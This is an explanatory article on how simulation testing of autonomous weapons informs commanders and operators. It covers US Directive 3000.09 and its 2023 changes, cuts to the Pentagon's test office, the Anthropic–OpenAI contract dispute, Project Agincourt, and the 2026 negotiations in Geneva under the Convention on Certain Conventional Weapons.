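# Simulation testing of autonomous weapons before deployment, and what it can tell their users

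## What a simulation test is meant to tell the user

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that roughly 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. Most existing ones follow fixed rules and use no machine learning.

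Militaries can do part of a weapon's pre-deployment testing in simulation, using a computed environment to exercise the weapon's software, a model of the weapon, or its human crew. Testers can repeat a simulated situation thousands of times and stage events too dangerous or expensive for a test range. The results matter most to the weapon's users, meaning the commander who authorises its use and the operator who activates it. Both have to act before knowing what the weapon will strike, so they rely on expectations that must come largely from tests until the weapon has seen combat.

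### Deciding before the target appears

The Phalanx, a Gatling gun on warships, is a defensive example. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on the automatic mode, and the gun finds and fires at them by itself. The anti-radar loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, is an offensive example. It flies to an area, circles, and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its memory. Horowitz describes a newer variety that would search for tanks instead, running each camera image through a classifier until it identifies one.

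With all of these weapons, the user chooses to activate the weapon but does not choose the individual target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and wants a treaty to restrict such weapons, concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that users must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC concedes that views differ on when an "attack" with such a weapon begins. The practical difficulty remains whichever view is right, because once a loitering munition that nobody can recall is launched, no person looks at the target and decides whether to strike.

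A Phalanx operator can at least switch the gun off. But as the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) points out, a supervisor who cannot foresee what a system will do next cannot judge when to step in, and air defence systems have already shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could stop them.

Users need a reliable expectation, meaning an accurate belief about how often and in what ways the weapon will fail in stated conditions. A user can have one without trusting the weapon. A commander who correctly believes that a weapon fails one time in five in heavy rain has a reliable expectation about a poor weapon, and can choose not to use it in those conditions.

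### Kinds of test

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system does the job its users need it to do. A seeker might recognise 95 per cent of the tanks in the contract's image library, pass verification, and then prove useless against tanks under camouflage netting because the library included none. Testers also speak of validating a simulator, which means comparing its outputs with real-world measurements for a stated purpose. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is good enough for a stated use.

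An engineering test, which the US military calls a developmental test, checks under controlled conditions whether a weapon and its parts perform as designed. The people running it usually know the system well, so they can avoid mistakes that other users might make. An operational test has typical users operate the weapon under realistic combat conditions. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that requires both kinds of test, includes human error and enemy decoys among the causes of failure, so a weapon that works perfectly for its designers can still fail under the directive's definition.

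Tests also differ in how much of the real world they contain. In a live trial, the weapon flies over a range with real sensors, motors and weather, including effects that nobody thought to look for. But a range lacks most of the conditions of war, such as civilians going about their business and an enemy with a stake in the result. Each flight also costs money and may use up a munition, so testers may get dozens of runs when they want thousands.

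A simulator with a human crew uses real people and computes everything around them. It tests the crew's judgement and workload, the layout of the display, and how the crew reacts when the weapon behaves unexpectedly. The simulation can run only as fast as the crew can work, which limits the number of runs. The crew also know they are not in danger, so they may act differently than they would in combat. If the same simulator is later used for training, the crew will also learn its errors.

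A fully computed simulation needs no crew and can run thousands of engagements overnight, including rare ones such as thirty missiles arriving together or a school bus crossing the line of fire. It matters a good deal whether the weapon's actual software is running inside it or only a model of the weapon, since a model exercises somebody's description of the code and not the code. In neither case can the simulation contain a phenomenon that nobody wrote into it. It can surprise its builders with the consequences of their assumptions, which is valuable, but it cannot show them that an assumption is false. For that they need measurements from outside. (US forces call these three forms live, virtual and constructive.)

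### Predictability and reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its intended function without failure. Predictability is how far people can foresee its behaviour and effects in given circumstances. A weapon can have one without the other, as the ICRC shows with the example of an anti-radar loitering munition. If the munition always detects the right type of signal and always hits the source, it is highly reliable, and the user knows the rule by which it operates. But the user still does not know which radar it will hit, when it will do so, or whether there will be civilians nearby. Conversely, shells from an old batch could land where the gunner aims, making their effects fairly predictable, yet be unreliable because a fifth of them are duds.

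Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes technical from operational predictability in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions in an actual deployment. The loitering munition has high technical predictability but low operational predictability, because its actions depend on what it encounters.

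A simulation test bears directly on technical predictability. It bears on operational predictability only as far as the testers knew where the weapon would go and what would be there, and extra runs do not supply that knowledge. The ICRC observes that limits on the task, area and duration make the consequences of an autonomous system easier to foresee. This seems right, since there would be fewer surprises in ten minutes over open sea than in six hours over a province. A commander can use the test to find out which limits matter. It is less settled how much predictability is enough. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, the press release issued with the study, noted that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce such a threshold.

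There is disagreement about whether failure rates can ever be enough. Writing about complex swarms, the ICRC argues that a commander who has only probability distributions, tied to the inputs someone anticipated, could hardly be said to anticipate the weapon's effects. The dependence on anticipated inputs is a stronger objection than the use of probabilities, because gunners have always worked with the scatter of their shells. That scatter is about the same in battle as on the range, once the gunner corrects for wind and temperature, but a swarm's error rate may be quite different in a street that no tester imagined. The commander's figure, however precise, would then be for a different situation.

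### What a useful result would contain

"Passed" is not much use to a user, and neither is a single percentage. For an anti-radar loitering munition, a useful result might look like this (the weapon and all the figures are invented):

- Conditions covered: coastal farmland, dry weather to moderate rain, three types of enemy radar. Half of 4,000 simulated flights included jamming of satellite navigation. None included decoy transmitters.
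- Failure rates: the munition attacked something other than an intended target in 3 of the 2,000 flights without jamming and in 41 of the 2,000 with it.
- Kinds of failure: of those 44 attacks, 34 hit a radar of the right type outside the assigned area, 5 hit the navigation radar of a civilian ship, and 5 had causes that appeared only once each.
- Signs that it has left its tested conditions: no satellite position for more than a minute, or a signal that matches two entries in its memory equally well.
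- What it does then: it stops searching, flies to a preset point and destroys itself.

A summary of the same flights could accurately give the munition's overall rate of avoiding wrong targets as 98.9 per cent. But a commander launching into heavy jamming should expect about one wrong attack in 49 flights, nearly double the overall rate, and one launching without jamming should expect about one in 667. The user also needs to know how often the munition ignores a radar that is there, because a weapon that never fires would have no unintended engagements.

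The kinds of failure matter because people can watch for an error they know about. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, in Popular Science, illustrates this. If testing shows that a targeting camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can look out for it. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and testing never revealed this, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) recommends that red teams, testers who play the enemy and try to make a system fail, turn their findings into a sort of user's guide to the system's weaknesses. He works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in AI testing, but the advice seems sound.

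No such guide will be complete. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate. Testers can still estimate how incomplete their list is. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. For the invented munition, that gives 5 in 4,000, or about a one in 800 chance that the next flight shows a new kind of failure. The estimate holds only for further flights in the same simulator with the same mixture of conditions, and it gives no information about failures the simulator cannot produce.

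The last two items on the list deserve as much testing as the rest, because a weapon will sooner or later meet something outside its tests, and the user then depends on it to recognize this and respond acceptably. A sensor that misreads a scene may produce no warning, because the misreading looks like an ordinary detection. Stopping is not always safe either. The ICRC gives the example of a self-driving car that halts on a busy highway. Similarly, a munition carrying fuel and a warhead still has to come down somewhere if it abandons its attack.

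### From the test to a justified expectation

Even an excellent test result justifies a user's expectation of how the weapon will behave only if four conditions all hold. The military has to field the same system that it tested. The simulator has to resemble the world in the respects that affect the weapon's behaviour. The test scenarios have to resemble the situations in which the weapon is used. And the user has to learn the result and remember it when using the weapon.

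Test results apply to a deployed weapon only if it runs the same software that was tested, and this condition is easily broken. Suppose that after the tests the manufacturer retrains a munition's image classifier to recognise a new enemy vehicle. A learned classifier uses the same parameters to recognise every kind of object, so adjusting them for one can change how it classifies others. The new version now mistakes a certain farm tractor for a target, but the published failure rates were measured on the old version. Some systems would change after testing by design, and the ICRC is especially worried about machine learning that can keep altering how a weapon functions after an attack has begun.

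A simulator needs to match the world in the details that affect the weapon, and realistic graphics are not always among them. For a weapon that homes on radio signals, the look of the trees is irrelevant, but it matters very much how the simulator computes radio waves bouncing off a hillside. Testing could miss the radiators because of a gap in these details. If the programmers gave people and engines realistic heat but made every building uniformly cool, the infrared sensor would never encounter a hot radiator, even in ten million runs.

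Even when a simulator renders every scene faithfully, the testers can choose the wrong scenes. Callahan imagines an AI surveillance system watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where civilians and irregular fighters drive the same model. His system only observes, but an autonomous weapon that selected trucks by their appearance would face the same recognition problem with worse consequences. If its testers ran it against army lorries on empty roads, a commander in that region would learn almost nothing from the failure rate they measured. Opponents also make it harder to choose the right scenes. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deception among the reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. An adaptive adversary, one who observes the weapon and changes behaviour to defeat it, will look for situations the testers left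 out, so scenarios that matched the war in its first month may not match it in the sixth.

The remaining link depends on what a person remembers. In the example of the invented munition, the testers found and recorded that most of its wrong attacks happened during jamming. This finding was reduced to one slide in the training course, which an operator saw in March. In October the operator launches the munition, and a light shows that it has lost its satellite position. The operator remembers mainly that the weapon passed its tests, and lets it fly on.

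## What the United States requires before fielding

The main US rules on testing these weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones.

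### What the tests have to show

Under the 2023 text, the Department of Defense must put every such weapon through verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these steps should "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries. They should also provide confidence that it will finish its engagements within the time, area, and other limits its commander and operator intend, or else break off or get more input from the operator, and that it is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

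The mention of adaptive adversaries makes this a demanding standard. A test in which the simulated enemy jams the same frequency in the same way on every run does not meet it, because a real enemy would try something else once the jamming stopped working. The 2023 text limits the requirement to countermeasures that are "realistic and practicable". Some limit is sensible, since nobody can test against every possible countermeasure, but this one relies on testers to judge correctly what the enemy can do.

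The directive defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, which can result from jamming, coding errors or unanticipated battlefield situations. It defines minimising failure more narrowly, as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

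So the Pentagon accepts, as any military must, that some of these weapons will sometimes hit the wrong thing. Senior officers do not always describe the standard that way. Adm. Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A commander who took "only" literally would expect too much of a weapon that had met the directive's standard.

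An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Read literally, this definition covers both a strike on an inflatable decoy and a strike on an ambulance. Unless testers also report what the weapon hit, a tally of unintended engagements could hide the difference between such strikes, which matters most to a commander.

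The directive gives no figures for "acceptable levels" or "sufficient confidence". A numerical standard would need at least a maximum error rate and a confidence level, such as 95 per cent confidence that the weapon attacks a wrong target in fewer than one flight in 1,000. The directive does, however, make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

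There is good reason not to set one threshold for every weapon, since a gun defending a ship on the open sea and a munition searching a town for tanks can do very different amounts of damage by mistake. The directive requires a standard of testing "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. It does not require that a figure be set for each weapon and given to its users, though its standard would allow this. Its provisions for users concern training, doctrine and clear displays. Commanders must use each weapon in a manner consistent with its testing, so they need to be told what the testing covered.

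### Two senior reviews

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs two approvals in addition to the Pentagon's ordinary approval procedures. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Among other things, they verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions.

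The second review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. By then, training must be available, a monitoring regime must be in place, and testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The officials also verify that testing has assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions. This wording is rather weak because it doesn't specify how reliable the weapon must be. The officials can still refuse approval if the results look poor, but they have to decide for themselves what counts as poor.

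The main exemption covers autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx. A weapon needs no senior review if operators supervise it, it targets objects, not people, and it defends a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for operators to handle themselves. The 2023 text added a similar exemption for defending remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some jammers. An anti-radar loitering munition that picks its own target would not qualify as semi-autonomous just because it attacks one type of radar, because under the directive a type of target is not a "specific target group". A new munition of this kind would need both reviews.

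Exempt weapons still have to be tested, but they don't need the check by senior officials from outside the programme. This seems reasonable for a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, where delay could sink the ship, although errors by air defences can be deadly too.

An approved weapon that is modified needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. This provision does not apply if the enemy changes tactics while the weapon stays the same. The Pentagon then has to notice the change through monitoring and decide whether to test again.

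The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate section of the directive that requires testing, so a weapon fielded this way should still have test results. But senior officials would no longer have to verify that the testing was realistic or that users had adequate training, the requirements a military in a hurry would be most tempted to skimp on. Lawmakers have drafted a notification requirement for such waivers, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

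Outsiders have little way of knowing how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### Retesting, monitoring and the place of simulation

The 2023 directive mentions simulation once, in its rules for changes made after the initial operational test. Testers must then check that the new software has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools "such as modeling and simulation" whenever feasible. Simulation suits this check because testers can run the old and new versions through the same thousands of situations and compare the results. An error in the simulator matters less when it affects both versions equally, though it can still hide a fault that appears only in conditions the simulator gets wrong.

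The checks must identify any new operating states. An operating state is a variable, or a set of variables, that reflects the status of the system. A loitering munition might have states for cruising, searching, attacking and aborting. If an update lets it keep searching after it loses its satellite position, that is a new state, and the test office can direct further tests of how the munition behaves in it. If the update also changes which states can follow which, for example by allowing an attack without a satellite position, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

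This scheme works better for rule-based software than for a learned classifier. Retraining could make the munition mistake a tractor for a tank without changing any state or transition. Under the directive, testers must also look for "other relevant changes", which would cover this error, but a list of states would not help them find it. They would have to run the retrained classifier on a wide range of images, including vehicles whose classification the retraining was not meant to change.

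Under the directive, the military service that owns the weapon, together with the research under secretary and the test office, must provide for monitoring after fielding to detect changes in the weapon or its environment that call for more testing. This depends on someone collecting data on what the weapon hit and comparing it with the test results, which is hard with a munition that destroys itself along with its target.

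The directive does not specify how good a simulation has to be. Two manuals the Pentagon issued in December 2024 partly address this. DoD Manual 5000.101 covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and DoD Manual 5000.102 covers the verification, validation and accreditation of simulations for such tests. Accreditation applies to a specific use, so a simulator accredited for predicting how rain affects a seeker would need separate accreditation for predicting the effects of jamming. The F-35 programme found it very hard to get a simulator accredited, even for a crewed aircraft.

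### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2023 text keeps most of the structure of the Department of Defense's 2012 directive. These are the changes that most affect testing:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy paragraph | Testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so |
| Stated purpose of the testing section | "To ensure" that they function as anticipated | Still "to ensure" it |
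| Enemy | Adaptive adversaries | Adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Software retests | Automated tools whenever feasible | The same, now naming simulation |
| New operating states | Each must undergo testing | Each must undergo tailored testing, "as directed by" the test office |
| Monitoring after fielding | No explicit requirement | Required |
| Legal review under an urgent waiver | Cannot be waived | The waiver clause no longer has this exception |

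"Sufficient confidence" is the more accurate phrase, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. It also gives officials more discretion, since they decide how much confidence is sufficient. The testing section still uses the older word, "ensure", and the directive does not explain the difference. One way to reconcile them is to treat "ensure" as the aim of testing and "sufficient confidence" as what testing can achieve. On that reading, some risk of failure remains after every successful test, and users should know how large it is.

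The change to the legal review may matter less than it appears. Another paragraph of the 2023 directive separately requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, and the waiver clause does not extend to that paragraph. (States also disagree about what international law requires of such reviews.)

The change on operating states could have larger effects. The 2012 wording automatically required testing of each new state, while the 2023 wording has the test office direct that work. This lets the office concentrate on the changes that matter and skip test flights for trivial ones, though it might miss an important change if it doesn't have enough experts.

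### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the directive an inadequate substitute for binding international law because it is only national policy. The group also objects that the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than meaningful human control. The Pentagon's wording is broad enough that a commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch, with no say over individual targets.

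In a news article on the 2023 update, the Department of Defense defended the directive by pointing out that all weapons already need extensive testing, reviews and management oversight, and that the directive requires "something more" for autonomous weapons outside the exemptions. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, presented the update as a way to stay at the forefront of both safety and development.

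The 2023 version of the directive created a working group on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, described the group to DefenseScoop as "essentially a clearing house" for developers who are unsure whether their system needs senior review. A developer who asks early can plan the necessary tests before spending most of the budget. The group includes a representative of the test office, so it can draw on that office's knowledge of what a realistic trial involves.

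The two sides are largely judging the directive by different measures. It is a fairly thorough process for making officials examine a new weapon closely before soldiers get it. It offers much less of a guarantee to civilians, or to a commander who wants a failure rate, and the strength of that guarantee depends on the people who carry out the directive.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the test office, officially the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Military Times (2025) reported that the order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

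The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results of the reorganisation in June 2026. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), it streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing across the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. The officers who assess individual programmes reported that they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar areas of warfare, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

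These officers told GAO that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They have an interest in the size of their own office, and they were describing a risk, not a failure in a particular weapon. Still, undocumented shortfalls are worrying because users cannot watch for faults that testers lacked the time or expertise to find.

The officers were also concerned that the military services could use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of autonomous weapons whatever the route, but that requirement does not guarantee that anyone independent looks at the results. Military Times (2026) reported that the middle tier falls outside the test office's formal mandate. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether explicit requirements are needed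 to ensure oversight of such programmes. It also raised the idea of storing digital test data in a repository managed by the Pentagon instead of a contractor.

More simulation could relieve some of the pressure. In a separate review, GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its testing policies to involve testers earlier, keep consulting the people who will use a weapon, and test repeatedly with tools such as digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. Digital twins would also create work, because someone has to check each one against the real weapon, and a smaller test office has fewer people to scrutinise that check.

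Monitoring may be patchy too. GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten are among more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon. They included tools for surveillance and decision-making as well as for identifying targets, and some were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't measure how often monitoring of autonomous weapons fails. But six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and a team that identifies a risk would normally plan to watch for it.

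### Anthropic, OpenAI and the question of who judges reliability

In February 2026, a dispute over AI contracts started a public argument about the reliability of autonomous weapons. According to AP, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted its contract to rule out military use of its technology for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

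Hegseth held that Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, AP reported.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published some of its terms. These permit all lawful uses but bar the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. They also cite the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment. OpenAI argued that running its models only in the cloud, not on devices such as the weapons themselves, provided further protection.

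The clause on human control adds little by itself, because the directive requires appropriate human judgement but does not require a person to approve each target. Most of the protection would have to come from testing and from technical limits on where the model runs. OpenAI relied on the Pentagon's process to establish whether a weapon was reliable, but Anthropic had already concluded that no weapon built on such a model would be reliable.

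Amodei's claim covers a whole class of models, but reliability depends on the task and conditions. A model that is very bad at picking targets in a city might still be able to tell warships from empty sea. The directive's process has weaknesses too, since it has no fixed threshold, allows exemptions and waivers, and relies on a test office with half its former staff. Large general-purpose models are also harder to test because they can respond to a far wider range of inputs than a radar seeker can, and testers cannot easily list the conditions in which they have shown the model to work.

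### The revision and Project Agincourt

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. That would leave judgements about reliability more firmly with the government.

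The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Under the 2023 directive, testers confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements". If a revised directive adopted the memorandum's definition of robustness, their job would be harder. They would have to simulate conditions the weapon was not designed for, and someone would have to decide how far outside the design to go. The memorandum also required officials to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national security AI, some of which may remain classified.

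The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No revised text appears to have been published by early December. The 2023 directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI, as NOTUS also reported, but it does require rigorous developmental and operational testing of AI, and a test of whether engineers can rapidly reprogram it.

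Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for updating the directive's definitions, arguing that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The definition affects which weapons get a senior review. Military planners expect to rely more on autonomy. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously.

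While the revision was pending, Hegseth moved to speed up fielding by other means. His September memo on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, directs that when commanders face the same threat, approving officials use test results another part of the military has already accepted. The memo also allows interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Reusing results avoids needless repeat tests, but two bases can face the same drone in different surroundings. A test in an empty desert would be a poor guide to how often a gun beside a busy airport would mistake a civilian aircraft for a drone.

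Hegseth also created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its organisers, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand and which to cut. They promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

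Such evidence could correct some of the weaknesses of simulation, because exercises involve real equipment and ordinary operators, and combat involves a real enemy instead of a programmed one. But a competition mainly shows which system performed best that day. A drone that beats its rivals over 20 flights might still strike a wrong target once in every 50 flights, and the organisers could easily never see it happen. Simulation remains useful for finding such rare failures if the simulator can produce them.

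National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a single task force that would handle operational testing, training and deployment. This could get test findings to operators quickly, since the same people would run the trials and train the operators. It also gives those people a reason to go easy on a system they are under pressure to deploy, which is the usual argument for an independent test office. A Senate bill would give a similar new command its own operational test authority.

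These plans do not remove the need for senior review under the 2023 directive. The directive's definition of fielding excludes exercises and experiments but includes putting a prototype into operational use. Project Agincourt could therefore hold its competitions and exercises before the second review, but any weapon subject to review would need approval, or a waiver, before its first use in combat. Combat results can help the Pentagon decide whether to buy more of a weapon, but they are not available to the first commander who has to decide whether to use it.

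## What states have proposed in Geneva

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US military. The main talks on international rules take place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this 1980 treaty has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

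In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an agreement, leaving open whether it would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group and kept a running draft called the rolling text. On the last day of the talks, he recorded that the text covered any system that can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its designers intended it for. According to the United Nations transcript, this includes a weapon that picks its own targets from a category set by its user, so an anti-radar loitering munition would be covered.

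### The duty to review new weapons

Many states are already legally required to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the US directive also requires legal reviews. Ukraine's delegate told the experts that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some parties have none, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 2 September.

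Someone reviewing an ordinary weapon such as a rifle can usually look at how accurately it shoots and what its bullets do to a body, and assume that a soldier will decide whom to shoot. The reviewer of an autonomous weapon also has to predict which objects the software will attack. That requires test results, because the specification describes only what the designers intended, and nobody can tell from a learned classifier's parameters what it will mistake for a tank.

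The law does not explicitly require predictability, but a delegate from Utrecht University told the experts that it is a practical necessity, because the duties to take precautions and to weigh civilian harm assume that people can foresee an attack's effects. The reviewer has to judge whether a commander using the weapon could weigh the harm from each attack, rather than weigh that harm in advance.

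Separate failure rates for different conditions are as useful to a reviewer as to a commander. The hypothetical munition from the first section made far more wrong attacks when satellite navigation was jammed, so a reviewer might approve it only for use where the enemy isn't jamming. The law sets no maximum error rate, so another reviewer might reject the munition altogether from the same figures.

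The duty to review a weapon begins while it is still an idea and there is little to test, so a state has to repeat the review as evidence comes in. The experts' December 2025 draft recommended further review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" as too permissive. The United Kingdom preferred "material", a more familiar standard in legal reviews, and the chair adopted that word. But states may not know how much a modification matters until they test it, especially when engineers have retrained a classifier.

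Other states have little chance to check any of this. The December draft encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, with allowances for military and commercial secrecy. Türkiye stated for the record that the final report should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

### From the December draft to the final report

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, deals with testing mainly in one recommendation. It says states should conduct tests, "including realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments, and train and instruct operators and those in the chain of command, to ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and "anticipated effects in different circumstances". A separate clause bans the use of a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated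 and limited" as the law of war requires.

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from June, July and September 2026. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory committee the following week, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His summary, Türkiye's statement shortly before adoption and an account by Human Rights Watch give this picture of the changes:

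| Subject | December 2025 draft | July to early September 2026 | Final report, as participants described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Should include "realistic simulations" | Realistic and variable environments in July; the chair's wording of 2 September dropped both adjectives | The chair's summary refers to measures that reduce risk across a weapon's life, without mentioning simulation |
| Predictability | Word absent; ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Ban kept; July draft also requires adequately predictable targeting functions | References removed, according to Human Rights Watch; the chair's summary still refers to "anticipated effects" |
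| Reliability | Word absent | July draft requires adequately reliable targeting functions | References removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| User's knowledge | States should ensure that people understand the weapon | From 3 September, states ensure that people can understand it | The chair's summary has "can be understood" |
| Legal review | Before deployment and after modifications with a significant impact | "Material" replaces "significant" | Each state follows its own legal obligations, on Türkiye's reading |

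Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This would be wrong if the comparison were with the December draft, which contains neither "predictability" nor "reliability". The terms had evidently been in an earlier version, since Stop Killer Robots was already calling for their restoration in March. They were back by July, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies the paragraph of the July draft that required all four qualities.

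On 1 September, in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to preserve that requirement. The chair's draft of 3 September still contained a revised version of the disputed paragraph, so the removal Human Rights Watch describes must have come in the last day and a half. The chair's summary, which omits both predictability and reliability, is consistent with this account, as is Austria's complaint that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

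Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the final text, but does not attribute this deletion to anyone. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained the deletion on 3 September by saying that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed concepts in the law of war and saw no shared interpretation of them. The US delegate said the same day that the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle. This is consistent with opposing the paragraph, but doesn't prove that the United States asked for its removal.

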